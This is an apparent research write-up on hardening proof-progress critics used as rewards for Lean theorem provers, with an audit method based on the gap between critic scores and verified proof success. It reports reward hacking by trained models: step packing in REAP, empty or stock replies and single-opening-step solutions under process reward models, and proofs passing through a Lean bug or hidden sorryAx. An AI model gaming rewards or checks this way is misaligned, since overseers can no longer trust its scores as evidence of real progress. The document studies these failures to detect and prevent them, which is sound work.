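# Hardening proof-progress critics against exploitation by the prover

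## What a proof-progress critic is and how it becomes a reward

A proof-progress critic is a machine-learning model that estimates how close an unfinished formal proof is to completion. A second model, the prover, proposes the proof's steps, and a proof assistant, a program that works in a formal language, checks each one. Researchers first built critics to guide the search for proofs. Some now propose using the critic's score as a reward when training the prover, because the usual reward, a verified proof, is too rare on hard theorems. The prover may then learn to reach states that score high but lead to no proof.

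### Proof states, tactics and the kernel

In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a proof starts with one goal, the theorem itself, and proceeds by commands called tactics. The Lean language reference defines a proof state as an ordered sequence of goals, each with its own hypotheses. A tactic either fails or replaces a goal with zero or more new ones, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. The paper on *NanoProof*, a small open-source prover (Kripner and Straka, 2026), gives the example of a theorem about two natural numbers. Splitting each number into the cases "zero" and "successor of another number" turns one goal into four, and the prover has to prove all four.

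Each tactic builds a piece of a proof term, the formal object that establishes the theorem. The kernel is a small program that only checks these terms. Because every finished proof goes through it, a bug in a tactic can cause a confusing error message but can't get an incorrect proof accepted. However, the kernel checks only validity and doesn't estimate whether a half-finished proof can be finished.

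A prover trained by reinforcement learning attempts many theorems, receives a reward for each attempt, and shifts towards the behaviour that earned higher rewards. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) defines the standard reward as R(x, y), which equals 1 if the attempt y proves the theorem x and 0 otherwise. This outcome reward is hard to exploit, but it is sparse because an attempt that goes wrong on its last line gets the same 0 as one that goes wrong on its first. The paper's training set contained 9,600 theorems, most of them chosen because an earlier search, using a great deal of compute, had already proved them. The starting model still failed all 32 attempts on 1,893 of these theorems, about a fifth, so the outcome reward gave it nothing to learn from on those.

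### Two kinds of score

A critic scores the intermediate proof states that an attempt passes through. The meaning of the score varies from system to system.

Some critics predict the chance that the prover will finish a proof from a given state. Li, Du and colleagues (2024) trained one for *HunyuanProver*, Tencent's Lean prover, and called it a process reward model. They let the prover search, labelled each state +1 if the search got from there to a finished proof and −1 if it did not, and fitted the critic to those labels. The scores depend on the prover used, because a stronger prover would finish proofs from some of the states labelled −1.

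Other critics predict how many steps remain. In *LeanProgress*, George, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched for proofs with an existing prover, kept the shortest one found for each theorem, and labelled every state along it with the number of tactics remaining. Most of these proofs were only one or two tactics long, so they kept 1% of the short ones and all of those over 20 steps. They then fine-tuned a language model with 1.3 billion parameters on this data. Given the state and the tactics applied so far, the model predicted the exact number of remaining steps for 75.8% of test states, with an average error of 3.15 steps. Given the state alone, it was exact for 62.5%, with an average error of 5.08 steps.

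*HunyuanProver* also has a step-counting critic, called the distance critic. Exact counts are hard to learn from scarce data, so Li and colleagues had the model narrow down the number by repeatedly halving the range. On a scale of 1 to 8, it would reach 6 by choosing the upper half (5 to 8), then the lower half of that (5 to 6), then 6. The actual scale runs to 64, and anything longer counts as 64. The early, coarse choices are easier to get right than the later ones, so the critic can often distinguish states near the end of a proof from those far from it, even when its exact count is unreliable.

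A critic that predicts the probability of a proof can assign 0 to an unprovable state, but a critic that predicts the number of remaining steps has no correct value to give it. George and colleagues trained and tested only on states from successful proofs, so their 75.8% accuracy applies to provable states and doesn't measure how well the critic recognizes dead ends. Newer systems make a similar choice. Kripner and Straka's critic predicts the depth of the remaining proof. In *REAP*, a search framework for Lean, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) fit their estimate of remaining cost only to proofs that had passed Lean's final check. Both systems take their search method from AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, and continue a line of work that includes the earlier HyperTree Proof Search.

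Even so, these critics help in search. A best-first search keeps a list of open states and always expands the most promising one. Li and colleagues ranked states by their distance critic instead of the prover's confidence. On the test set of miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly competition-style problems, this raised the share solved from 64.8% to 68.4%, or nine more of the 244 problems. George and colleagues mixed the two signals, with weight α on the predicted steps and 1 − α on the prover's log-probability. On theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, the success rate was 41.4% without the critic and 45.2% at α = 0.2.

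At α = 1, where the score depends only on the predicted steps, the success rate fell to 18.5%. The same critic adds almost four points as a minor part of the score but eliminates more than half of the successes when used alone. Li and colleagues suggest that such problems are to be expected because best-first search relies only on the critic's score, so the critic's errors carry over into the search.

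### From score to reward

George and colleagues name reinforcement learning as a promising next use for their predictions, since a step count could reward partial progress where the outcome reward is all or nothing. The simplest way to do this is to add the two:

training reward = outcome reward + λ × shaping reward

The shaping reward is extra reward for intermediate steps, computed here from the critic, and the shaping weight λ sets how much it counts. In its simplest form, the shaping reward for a tactic is the critic's score of the resulting state. A step-counting critic needs a conversion first so that fewer remaining steps earn more reward. In their search, Wang and colleagues raise a constant to the power of the predicted number of steps, which would also work here. With a constant of 0.9, a state one step from the end scores 0.9 and a state five steps away scores 0.59.

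There is some evidence that denser feedback helps. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, combined the outcome reward with a reward for each tactic, based on Lean's error messages rather than a learned critic. In a failed attempt, each tactic before the first error received −0.05 and each one from the error onwards received −0.1. With 64 attempts per problem, their prover gained 2.5 percentage points on miniF2F, compared with 1.2 from training on the outcome reward alone. The difference is modest, and the result does not show whether a learned critic would do as well.

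The return of an attempt is the sum of the rewards along it. A return of 0.3 may be excellent on a hard theorem and poor on an easy one, so training algorithms subtract a baseline from the return. The most common baseline, described in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), is the return that the current prover can expect from the same state. The return minus the baseline is called the advantage. The update makes the tactics used more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

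The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against confusing a baseline with a penalty or an extra reward. A baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the expected update unchanged and affects only the noise. In much of reinforcement learning, "critic" means the model that supplies this baseline, so the critic's errors do not change the training objective. A proof-progress critic does change the objective when its score is part of the reward.

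Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does not use a learned baseline. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as comparing several answers to one question. In theorem proving, the prover attempts the same theorem several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

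If a prover makes four attempts with the outcome reward only, and only the first succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the standard deviation of 0/1 rewards with a share p of successes as √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.433 here. The successful attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If all four attempts had failed, or all four had succeeded, every advantage would be 0.

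Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare successes count for more. In a group of 32, the size He and colleagues used, a lone success gets an advantage of about 5.6. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), dividing by a small standard deviation can also make the updates unstable. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division.

A shaping reward is added so that the prover can learn from a group in which every attempt fails and the rewards would otherwise all be equal. But in such a group, the critic's scores alone determine which attempts the update reinforces.

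During proof search, the critic scores states that a fixed prover reaches. If it overrates a state, the search wastes some effort but can still try another branch. Training on the critic's scores moves the prover towards whatever scored well. Over many updates, its attempts drift towards states the critic overrates, so a critic that was accurate on the old states can be badly wrong on the new ones.

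### An example: n ≤ n^2

A small theorem is enough to show the problem: every natural number, including 0, is at most its square. The starting state, S, has a single goal, n ≤ n^2.

The prover can use the tactic `apply le_of_lt`, where the lemma `le_of_lt` states that a < b implies a ≤ b. According to the Lean community's *Basic tactics / assumptions* page, `apply` matches the goal against a lemma's conclusion and leaves the lemma's premises as new goals. This produces state D, with the goal n < n^2. Lean correctly accepts the step because the strict inequality implies the weak one. But the strict inequality is false at n = 0 and n = 1, so no sequence of tactics can finish the proof from D. Kim and Yun note more generally that a tactic which passes Lean's checks is locally sound even if it contributes nothing to closing the proof.

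The better approach is to split into cases. If n is 0, the goal becomes 0 ≤ 0^2, which Lean's automation proves immediately. Otherwise n is k + 1 for some natural number k, and the remaining goal, state H, is k + 1 ≤ (k + 1)^2. State H is provable because k + 1 is at least 1, so multiplying it by itself cannot make it smaller. LeanSearch, a search engine for Lean's library, lists a more general lemma, `le_self_pow`: a ≤ a^n whenever 1 ≤ a and n ≠ 0. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), a user proves the similar inequality n^2 ≤ n^3 by the same split.

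Suppose a critic scores the three states as follows. The numbers are invented for the example.

| State | Goal | Critic's score | Realized proof success |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | n ≤ n^2 | 0.4 | – |
| D | n < n^2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| H | k + 1 ≤ (k + 1)^2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

For a stated prover and budget, realized proof success is the share of attempts from a state that end in a proof the kernel accepts. A stronger prover or a larger budget would change it at H, but at D it is 0 regardless. The value–success gap is the critic's score minus realized success. It is 0.9 at D and −0.2 at H.

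A critic trained only on successful proofs could plausibly make this mistake, because every strict inequality in its training data would have had a proof. With the basic shaping reward, the move to D immediately earns 0.9λ and the move to H earns 0.6λ.

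## What exploitation looks like, and what the proof assistant already prevents

Exploitation is behaviour that raises the critic's score without raising the rate of verified proofs. It depends on errors in the critic, but an error alone is not exploitation. The critic's score of 0.9 for state D is an error, but a prover that never reaches D does not exploit it.

Suppose the prover at first moves to D in 20% of its attempts and to H in the other 80%. The average critic score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66, and the prover finishes 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of its proofs. The critic looks accurate because its overestimate at D and its underestimate at H nearly cancel out. If training reverses the proportions, the average score rises to 0.84 while the success rate falls to 16%. The critic still makes the same errors at D and H, but the prover now moves mostly to D, where the overestimate raises its score.

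### Faults outside the critic

A prover can also earn undeserved reward when the critic scores correctly, for example because a theorem was badly formalized. The kernel certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it doesn't check that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five Lean benchmarks and their variants. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and 398 of these came with mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample to the theorem. In one combinatorics problem the hypotheses contradicted each other, so any conclusion followed from them. The statement needs to be corrected in such a case, because a proof that uses the contradiction is valid and a critic that scores the problem as nearly finished is right.

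The other cause is a flaw in the software that reports whether a proof passed. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let the tactic `apply?` report success even though the theorem had skipped the normal kernel check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover trained by reinforcement learning, to this bug.

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, audited the same prover's 7-billion-parameter version on problems from the Putnam competition. They listed the axioms behind every proof that compiled and looked for `sorryAx`, the axiom Lean uses to fill an unproved gap. With 32 attempts per problem, the audit removed 4 proofs found by plain sampling and 11 found by tree search. With 128 attempts, it removed 8 and 19, respectively. All of these proofs had passed a text scan for the word `sorry`. A prover might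 also alter the theorem it was given, so the evaluation of *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), Meituan's prover, checks that the theorem is unchanged.

Comparing critic scores with proof success can miss these faults, because a fake or trivial proof counts as a success. Anyone auditing a critic has to remove the faults first.

### What Lean rules out and what it leaves open

If its checker is sound, Lean blocks the crudest ways of faking progress, but a legal step may still be worthless. A prover can't use false algebra or skip a case, and any lemma it introduces without proof becomes an open goal.

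The mildest problem is a step that does nothing useful. A prover can add the fact 0 = 0 to its hypotheses, or reorder a sum and then restore the original order. Wang and colleagues block some of this in *REAP* by discarding any tactic that leads back to a state already on the current search path. But a tactic that adds a trivial hypothesis produces a new state, so this rule doesn't discard it.

Outside theorem proving, *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes how an AI agent could exploit a language model that judges its work. If the judge looks for repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, the agent can run the same test several times. The remedy was a set of fixed rules that detect repetition and empty commands. These rules only subtract reward, so the agent can't gain reward by satisfying them.

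In Kim and Yun's experiments, average proof length stayed stable under all the rewards they tried, which is some evidence that useless steps don't appear automatically. However, their reward gave the prover little reason to pad a failed attempt, since tactics in failed attempts never earned a positive reward.

False goals that look simple are more dangerous, because the prover can't recover from them without backtracking. Many tactics replace a goal with a stronger one, as `apply le_of_lt` does when it leads from S to D. Others discard information. For example, `clear` removes hypotheses, which makes the state shorter and possibly unprovable.

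Simple measures of progress can even favour such moves. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025), a report on another Lean prover, describes a reward that compares the number of open goals before and after each tactic. By that measure, the sensible case split on n ≤ n^2 is a step backwards because it turns one goal into two, while the move to D keeps the count at one.

A learned critic may do better, but plausible false statements also fool capable models. *AI4SLT* (2026), a Lean library for statistical learning theory, reports three false target statements that had survived several rounds of an AI agent's own review. One used a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve that was not monotone. The agent kept failing to finish the proofs and proposed ever larger rewrites, until a human found the problem by constructing counterexamples. No one had trained the agent to produce statements that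 would pass its review, so a prover under training pressure could plausibly do worse.

The last route is to pack many operations into what the system counts as one step. This matters for critics that predict how many steps remain, and it is the only one of the three routes with detailed measurements from Lean.

### Step packing in REAP

Wang and colleagues trained Reaper-1, a prover with 1.7 billion parameters, on existing proofs and then in five stages of reinforcement learning. They did not add a shaping reward. Their system searched for proofs, Lean checked them, and the prover trained on the ones that passed. The critic steered the search towards states with few predicted steps remaining. Every tactic submitted to Lean counted as one step, however much work it did.

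Lean's syntax makes this easy to exploit. The combinator `<;>` runs a second tactic on every goal the first produces, and a `have` can contain the entire proof of an intermediate fact. The search counts each of these as one step.

| Measure | After supervised training | After RL stage 4 | After RL stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F problems solved within 32 searches (pass@32) | 62.3% | 78.3% | 79.9% |
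| Mean steps per proof | 21.7 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Median length of a step, in characters | 19 | 23 | 66 |
| Tactic names per step | 1.38 | 1.38 | 2.80 |
| Steps containing `<;>` | 2.9% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Median time for Lean to evaluate a step | 12.0 ms | 15.2 ms | 43.2 ms |

The figures on proofs and their steps come from the 151 problems that all three versions solved, so a change in difficulty can't explain them. The evaluation times cover all of the about 48.6 million tactics tried during the searches.

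The prover clearly improved. By stage 4 it solved 40 problems it had previously missed and failed one it had previously solved, and in stage 5 it solved four more without losing any. It also found better routes to proofs on the shared problems, where the average successful search tree shrank from 2,368 nodes to 162 and then to 119.

But the step count improved for two different reasons. A rough estimate, multiplying steps per proof by tactic names per step, gives about 30 tactics per proof after supervised training, 15 or 16 after stage 4, and 15 after stage 5. The proofs really did get shorter between supervised training and stage 4. Between stages 4 and 5, the number of steps fell by more than half but the number of tactics hardly changed, so most of that improvement seems to come from putting about as many tactics into fewer steps.

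Lean's running time also fell much less than the step count did. From stage 4 to stage 5, the number of tactic evaluations dropped by 66.7%, but total evaluation time dropped by only 24.6%, from 1,067 hours to 805. The supervised model had used 699 hours. Lean also accepted a smaller share of the proposed tactics, 35.0% compared with 61.3% at stage 4, since a long command can fail in more places.

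Wang and colleagues write that the model "increasingly exploits" these constructs, and they list this as a limitation of using the step count to measure how much work a proof takes. A reward based on that count would make the problem worse. If a state's score is 0.9 to the power of the number of remaining steps, a state ten steps from the end scores 0.35. If the prover packs the same ten tactics into one command, the state scores 0.9, even though Lean does no less work.

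It is less clear whether the packing is exploitation in the full sense. It may have helped the prover solve more problems, because a search with a fixed budget finds a proof more easily when the proof is only a few steps long. No experiment measured how much of the gain from 78.3% to 79.9% came from packing. The data do show that the step count can halve while the success rate barely changes.

The choice of training examples may have created part of the pressure. Partway through stage 5, from batch B13 onwards, the researchers kept at most two successful proofs per theorem, choosing those with the lowest estimated cost. This rule favours packed proofs, but it can't have started the trend. The median length of the tactics tried in search had already grown from 29 characters in the first batch (B00) to 79 in B09 and about 85 just before the rule took effect. It reached 94 in B13 and then stayed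 almost flat. The rule may have contributed to that last increase or helped to maintain the style, but each batch used different theorems and there was no comparison run without the rule.

The critic's influence during the final search was also small. With the critic's predictions fixed at zero, the stage 5 prover solved 193 problems instead of 195, and its proofs averaged 17.4 steps instead of 16.5. These averages are higher than the 5.2 in the table because they include every successful search on a larger set of problems. By then the tendency to pack was mostly in the prover itself, so removing the critic would not have undone it.

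### Evidence from informal mathematics

The closest evidence about policies trained directly on a learned score comes from mathematics written in ordinary language, where a process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution and no proof assistant checks the steps.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition. The training used GRPO with a PRM's score as the only reward, and accuracy was recorded separately. The paper used two PRMs, Skywork and Qwen. Skywork estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, and the reward was its score after the last step. Qwen looks for the first wrong step, and the reward was its lowest score for any step.

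With Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The paper's abstract summarizes these results as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, which is slightly imprecise for Skywork.

The model trained on Qwen's score learned to give the same reply to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mistake, so a PRM that detects mistakes has nothing to penalize. The model trained on Skywork's score wrote elaborate, flawed solutions instead. To measure how much of its reward came from style, the researchers reworded its solutions to new problems while preserving the mathematics. The average score dropped from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model averaged 0.246, so rewording removed 43% of the gain from training (0.169 of 0.395).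 Rewording ordinary solutions had barely affected the scores of a larger Skywork model, so the drop is unlikely to be an effect of rewording in general. The remaining 57% of the gain is weak evidence of better mathematics, since almost none of the answers were right.

Tiwari and colleagues report no run that rewarded the model for correct answers, so the low accuracy alone doesn't show that the PRM made the model worse. The AIME is very hard for a model of this size, and accuracy might have stayed near zero even with that reward. The divergence between reward and accuracy is still solid evidence of exploitation.

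Their other tests suggest that testing a PRM in advance may not show whether it will hold up in reinforcement learning. They used an optimizer to find 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On the small Skywork model, these tokens raised the average score from 0.237 to 0.954. On Qwen the attack failed and the score went down, yet Qwen was the PRM that collapsed completely in reinforcement learning.

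Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, ran a better-controlled comparison by training two PRMs from the same base model on the same solutions. The supervised PRM learned from human labels for each step, and the unsupervised one from a language model's own probabilities that a step was correct. They then trained three policy models with each PRM, using three random seeds per setting, and compared the results with training on correct final answers. All runs used PURE, which bases the reward on roughly the worst step of a solution.

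Under the supervised PRM, a general 7-billion-parameter policy collapsed after about 30 iterations and began to submit empty or nearly empty replies, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. Under the unsupervised PRM, the same policy lasted until about iteration 100. It then learned to write one correct opening step and stop. In one example, it split an absolute-value equation into two cases, solved neither, and scored 0.99.

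Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third PRM by the supervised method, using labels generated by the unsupervised PRM. This time the policy put its whole solution into a single long step. Because the empty replies disappeared when only the labels changed, they conclude that the pattern of labels mainly determines which kind of hacking appears.

Two of the policies, both specialized in mathematics, completed all 532 iterations under the unsupervised PRM with no sign of hacking. The smaller one averaged about 47% on three benchmarks, compared with 43% after training on correct answers, so training on a learned reward can give better results than training on the true one for a while. Adding the true reward on 10% of the data did not reliably prevent hacking. With the supervised PRM, the smaller mathematics model started hacking earlier with this addition than without it.

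### What can carry over to Lean

Fluent but false reasoning can't carry over directly to Lean, because an invalid tactic returns an error and produces no new proof state for the critic to score. The Qwen PRM is meant to find the first wrong step, and Lean does this exactly.

Empty replies are also a poor strategy if the critic scores proof states, because an empty attempt leaves the theorem at S, where the score is still 0.4. The exception is a reward that adds the full score again at every step, which lets the prover accumulate reward through harmless moves.

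Exploiting the critic with a single correct opening step works almost the same way in a proof assistant. The tactic `apply le_of_lt` is a legal, sensible-looking start, and the prover loses nothing by abandoning the proof once it has received the reward for that step.

*REAP* shows that packing a whole solution into one step also carries over, although the incentive is different. Under PURE, a one-step solution gives the PRM only one chance to find a bad step. In *REAP*, fewer steps mean a lower cost. A critic that predicts the probability of a proof gives the prover less incentive to pack steps together, since a state is equally provable whether one command or ten led to it.

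Exploitation through style is harder to judge. A critic that reads only the proof state doesn't receive comments or the wording of an argument, which removes much of what the Skywork-trained model exploited. But the prover controls some of the text in the state, including the names of hypotheses and any facts it adds. The *LeanProgress* critic can also read the earlier tactics. A prover could learn to write text that the critic associates with nearly finished proofs, and Lean would not reject it. Kim and Yun did not test learned reward models, for lack of large sets of labelled Lean proofs, so their results don't show how likely this is.

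Lean can check every attempt, a clear advantage over the informal experiments, in which Gadetsky and colleagues mixed in the true reward on only a tenth of the data. Checking every attempt helps only on theorems the prover sometimes solves.

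## Measuring the gap between critic value and realized proof success

To find out whether a prover exploits its critic, researchers can take states the prover reaches, try to finish the proofs from there, and compare the success rate with the critic's scores. The value–success gap is the average difference:

gap = average of V(s) − P(s) over the states s that the current prover visits

V(s) is the critic's score for state s, read as a probability, and P(s) is the realized rate of proof success from s for a stated prover and budget. The gap is the mean of V(s) − P(s) over a set of states, so a positive gap means the critic overrates those states on average.

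The average needs to cover the states the current prover visits. In the n ≤ n^2 example, the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.68 as the share of attempts that move to D rises from 20% to 80%, but a test set collected before training would give 0.02 both times.

Similar measures exist for other learned rewards. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, subtracts the mean true reward from the mean learned reward, and advises also reporting both means, since the difference alone doesn't show which one moved. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) averages the absolute error over visited states and actions. In the example, the absolute error would rise from 0.34 to 0.76. The initial 0.34 already shows that the critic is inaccurate, but this measure counts underrated and overrated states equally, although only overrated states give the prover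 undeserved reward.

### Running an audit

An audit takes four steps:

1. Let the current prover attempt a fixed set of theorems that it doesn't train on, and record each state it reaches along with the critic's score.
2. Draw a random sample of these states.
3. Run a fixed prover with a fixed budget from each sampled state.
4. Check every finished proof with the kernel, and compare the share of successes with the mean score.

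Step 3 should use the same saved copy of the prover in every audit. If the current prover finished the proofs, a higher success rate could mean either that it reaches better states or that it has become better at finishing. Ideally, the saved copy and its budget are the ones that produced the critic's training labels. With a weaker prover or a smaller budget, even a perfect critic would show a positive gap.

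The final check has to cover the whole proof, starting from the original theorem. Wang and colleagues note that a search can mark a theorem as solved even though a tactic has deferred part of the work, so *REAP* replays the chosen tactics from the start and checks the result again. Kripner and Straka found that their interface to Lean accepted some invalid proofs, so they now export each proof as standalone Lean code and verify it separately.

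States from the same attempt resemble each other, so sampling only one state per attempt is safer. This underweights long attempts, but an auditor can correct for that by weighting each sampled state by the number of states in its attempt.

If n states get one attempt each and a share p succeed, the standard error of the success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 400 states and 30% success, this is √(0.3 × 0.7/400), or about 0.023, so the 95% margin is about 4.5 percentage points either way. The difference between two such audits has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, so a change of less than about 6 points could easily be chance.

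Trying many states once gives a better estimate of the average than trying a few states repeatedly. Suppose the fixed prover always succeeds from 30% of the states and never from the rest. Four attempts at each of 100 states take as much compute as one attempt at each of 400, but the standard error doubles to 0.046 because the repeated attempts add no information. Repeated attempts are useful for judging individual states. *VinePPO* (2024), which trains language models to solve mathematics problems in ordinary language, uses 256 continuations per state for this purpose, giving a standard error of at most 0.031 for each state.

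### Critics that don't predict a probability

If a critic predicts remaining steps, its predictions must be converted into success probabilities. The simplest way is to measure how often the fixed prover succeeds at each predicted distance, before turning on the shaping reward, and use these rates as V(s). Suppose the fixed prover finishes 70% of the states with a prediction of one to three steps and 40% of those with four to ten. If the trained prover later reaches mostly states in the first group, but the fixed prover finishes only 30% of them, the gap for that group is 0.4.

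An auditor could instead compare predicted with actual steps, but only finished proofs have an actual number of steps, so the comparison would omit state D no matter how short a proof the critic predicted. It is still a useful addition if the auditor counts steps as the critic does. Kripner and Straka's critic predicts the depth of the proof, and Wang and colleagues' critic predicts the number of steps needed for the hardest remaining subgoal. If a case split leaves one goal that needs one tactic and another that needs three, both critics should predict four steps before the split, although the proof contains five tactics.

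Some critics only rank states. *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trained a critic for a Lean prover on pairs of states. It learned to score a later state in a successful proof above an earlier one, and a state on the successful path above an alternative that had not led to a proof. This training determines only the order of the scores, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of success. The conversion used for step counts works for these scores too.

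Wu and colleagues list as a limitation that they "do not have a stable metric to measure critic models", which made it difficult to improve the critic from one version to the next. The value–success gap is a reasonable candidate for such a metric if the theorems, the finishing prover and the budget stay the same. Their search data would not have been enough to calculate it, because in the later rounds they searched only the half of the unproved theorems that the critic ranked highest and had no new outcomes for the rest.

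### Random states and top-scored states

A random sample can miss early exploitation. If 1% of the visited states are like D, with a gap of 0.9, a sample of 400 would contain about four of them. They would add only 0.009 to the average gap, well below the standard error of 0.023. Training reinforces high-scoring attempts, so these states are likely to become more common. A second sample, drawn from the highest-scoring states, would find them much sooner.

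The random sample is still needed to estimate how much of the prover's behaviour the problem affects. Picking the highest scores also biases the top-scored sample towards states that the critic happens to overestimate, even if the prover has learned nothing about the critic.

Suppose 100 states all have a 50% chance of success, and the critic's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so the top score will be around 0.75, or 0.25 too high. Averaging the top five scores reduces the overestimate only to about 0.20. With 1,000 states, the top score would be about 0.32 too high.

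The bias is smaller if the states really differ in quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the expected true value of an item from its noisy score. For normally distributed values and errors, with errors that average zero, it is

expected true value = mean + (score − mean) × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error))

If true success varies between states with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the error again has a standard deviation of 0.1, the factor is 0.04/0.05, or 0.8. A state that the critic scores 0.3 above the mean then has a true success rate only 0.24 above the mean, on average. In the earlier example the states were all equally good, so the factor was 0 and the whole excess was error.

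An auditor therefore needs to measure a baseline on the starting prover, before the shaping reward is switched on, using the same number of states and the same selection rule. If the top-scored gap was 0.25 then and is 0.27 now, there is little sign of exploitation. If it has grown to 0.60, selection alone can't explain the increase.

Wahi also recommends comparing the gap with that of the starting policy, for a different reason. A critic that scores every state 0.1 too high is badly calibrated but ranks the states correctly. Subtracting the starting policy's gap removes this constant error, but it also hides any exploit that the starting prover already used, so that gap is worth examining separately.

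### Reading the trend

The table shows how the results might develop from a first audit with a mean score of 0.45 and a success rate of 0.40. All the numbers are invented.

| Later audit | Mean score | Success | Gap | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise equally | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | The prover reaches better states |
| Score rises, success flat | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 | The prover raises the score without reaching better states |
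| Score rises, success falls | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.40 | Overrated states are replacing provable ones |
| Success rises faster than score | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 | The critic underrates the prover's new states |

A rising score with flat success is the basic sign of exploitation, and the runs by Tiwari and colleagues, where reward rose sharply while accuracy stayed below 4%, are an extreme case. Wahi describes a production system that revised a prompt automatically. One revision copied the vocabulary an AI judge preferred, and the pass rate for explanation quality rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. In Lean, a weak prover is another possible explanation to rule out. If the fixed prover can finish almost none of the proofs, success will stay flat however much the states improve, and a larger budget is needed to see a difference.

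Falling success is more serious. In Gao and colleagues' noise model, a higher score always goes with a higher true value on average, though the true value rises less than the score. Such random error can make success lag behind the score but can't make success fall. A fall suggests that the critic systematically overrates some type of state and that the prover has found states of that type. This is a good reason to reduce the shaping weight λ, at least until someone has examined those states.

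If success rises faster than the score, the prover has probably improved beyond what the critic's scores reflect. The shaping reward then undervalues good moves, but this isn't exploitation. A small group of overrated states could still be hidden among the underrated ones, so the top-scored sample remains useful.

Measuring the gap won't catch every kind of exploitation. If a prover collects reward repeatedly through harmless moves, the critic may still be right about every state the prover visits, which makes the gap zero. An audit should therefore also report how many of the original theorems the current prover proves and how much shaping reward it collects per attempt.

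### False alarms

The gap can also grow when the prover isn't exploiting the critic. One common cause is a change in the mix of problems. Kripner and Straka's training system selects theorems at the edge of the prover's ability. After a set number of attempts, it gives less weight to theorems the prover has repeatedly proved and to those it has never proved. As the prover improves, easy theorems become rarer in training, so the success rate there can fall.

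A change in the mix of theorems can change the gap considerably. If a critic is accurate on easy theorems but scores hard ones 0.2 too high, raising the share of hard theorems from 20% to 60% triples the gap, from 0.04 to 0.12. Measuring the gap on a fixed set of audit theorems prevents this.

A smaller search budget lowers proof success without changing the critic's scores. Wang and colleagues report that the finished Reaper-1 prover solves 79.9% of miniF2F with 8,192 search steps per attempt and 77.0% with 512, a difference of seven problems. The drop is small, but the prover had 32 attempts at each problem, and an audit with one attempt per state may be more sensitive. During training, they doubled the budget at each stage, from 512 to 8,192. Raising the budget increases success, which can hide a growing gap.

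If the budget is a time limit, the fixed prover completes fewer search steps on slower or busier machines, which can go unnoticed. Setting the budget in search steps avoids most of this problem, although Lean may still cut off slow tactics.

Updating the finishing prover can change the gap if the critic's labels still come from an older prover. The newer prover will usually finish more proofs, which makes the gap negative, but the gap can be positive if the newer prover has become worse at some kinds of proof. To test for this, the auditor can keep a set of states from the first audit and rerun them. A changed gap on those states suggests a change in the critic, the finishing prover or the budget. If the gap has grown only on newly visited states, the more likely cause is a shift in which states the prover visits.

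Even then, the prover may have moved for good reasons, such as learning a style of proof that is rare in the critic's training data. In that case, the critic should overestimate some states and underestimate others. If its errors are mostly overestimates and the prover visits the overrated states increasingly often, exploitation is the better explanation.

### How a good average can hide exploitation

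Grouping states by score can expose a critic's errors when they cancel out, as they nearly do at D and H before training. In that example, the states that score 0.9 never lead to a proof. But if many good states also score 0.9, the group can still look well calibrated even though it contains D-like states.

*VinePPO* shows how misleading an overall measure can be. It examines the value network in PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, where the network supplied a baseline rather than a reward, so there was nothing to exploit. The network's explained variance, the share of variation in outcomes that its predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9, which would normally indicate a good critic.

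The researchers then tested a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a dataset of competition problems, running 256 continuations from each of many intermediate states to measure the success rate. The value network often rated states with almost no chance of success as good, and states with a high chance as bad. The share of its predictions within 0.05 of the measured success rate started low and reached only about 65%. When it had to pick the best of five possible next steps from the same state, it did little better than chance for most of the training.

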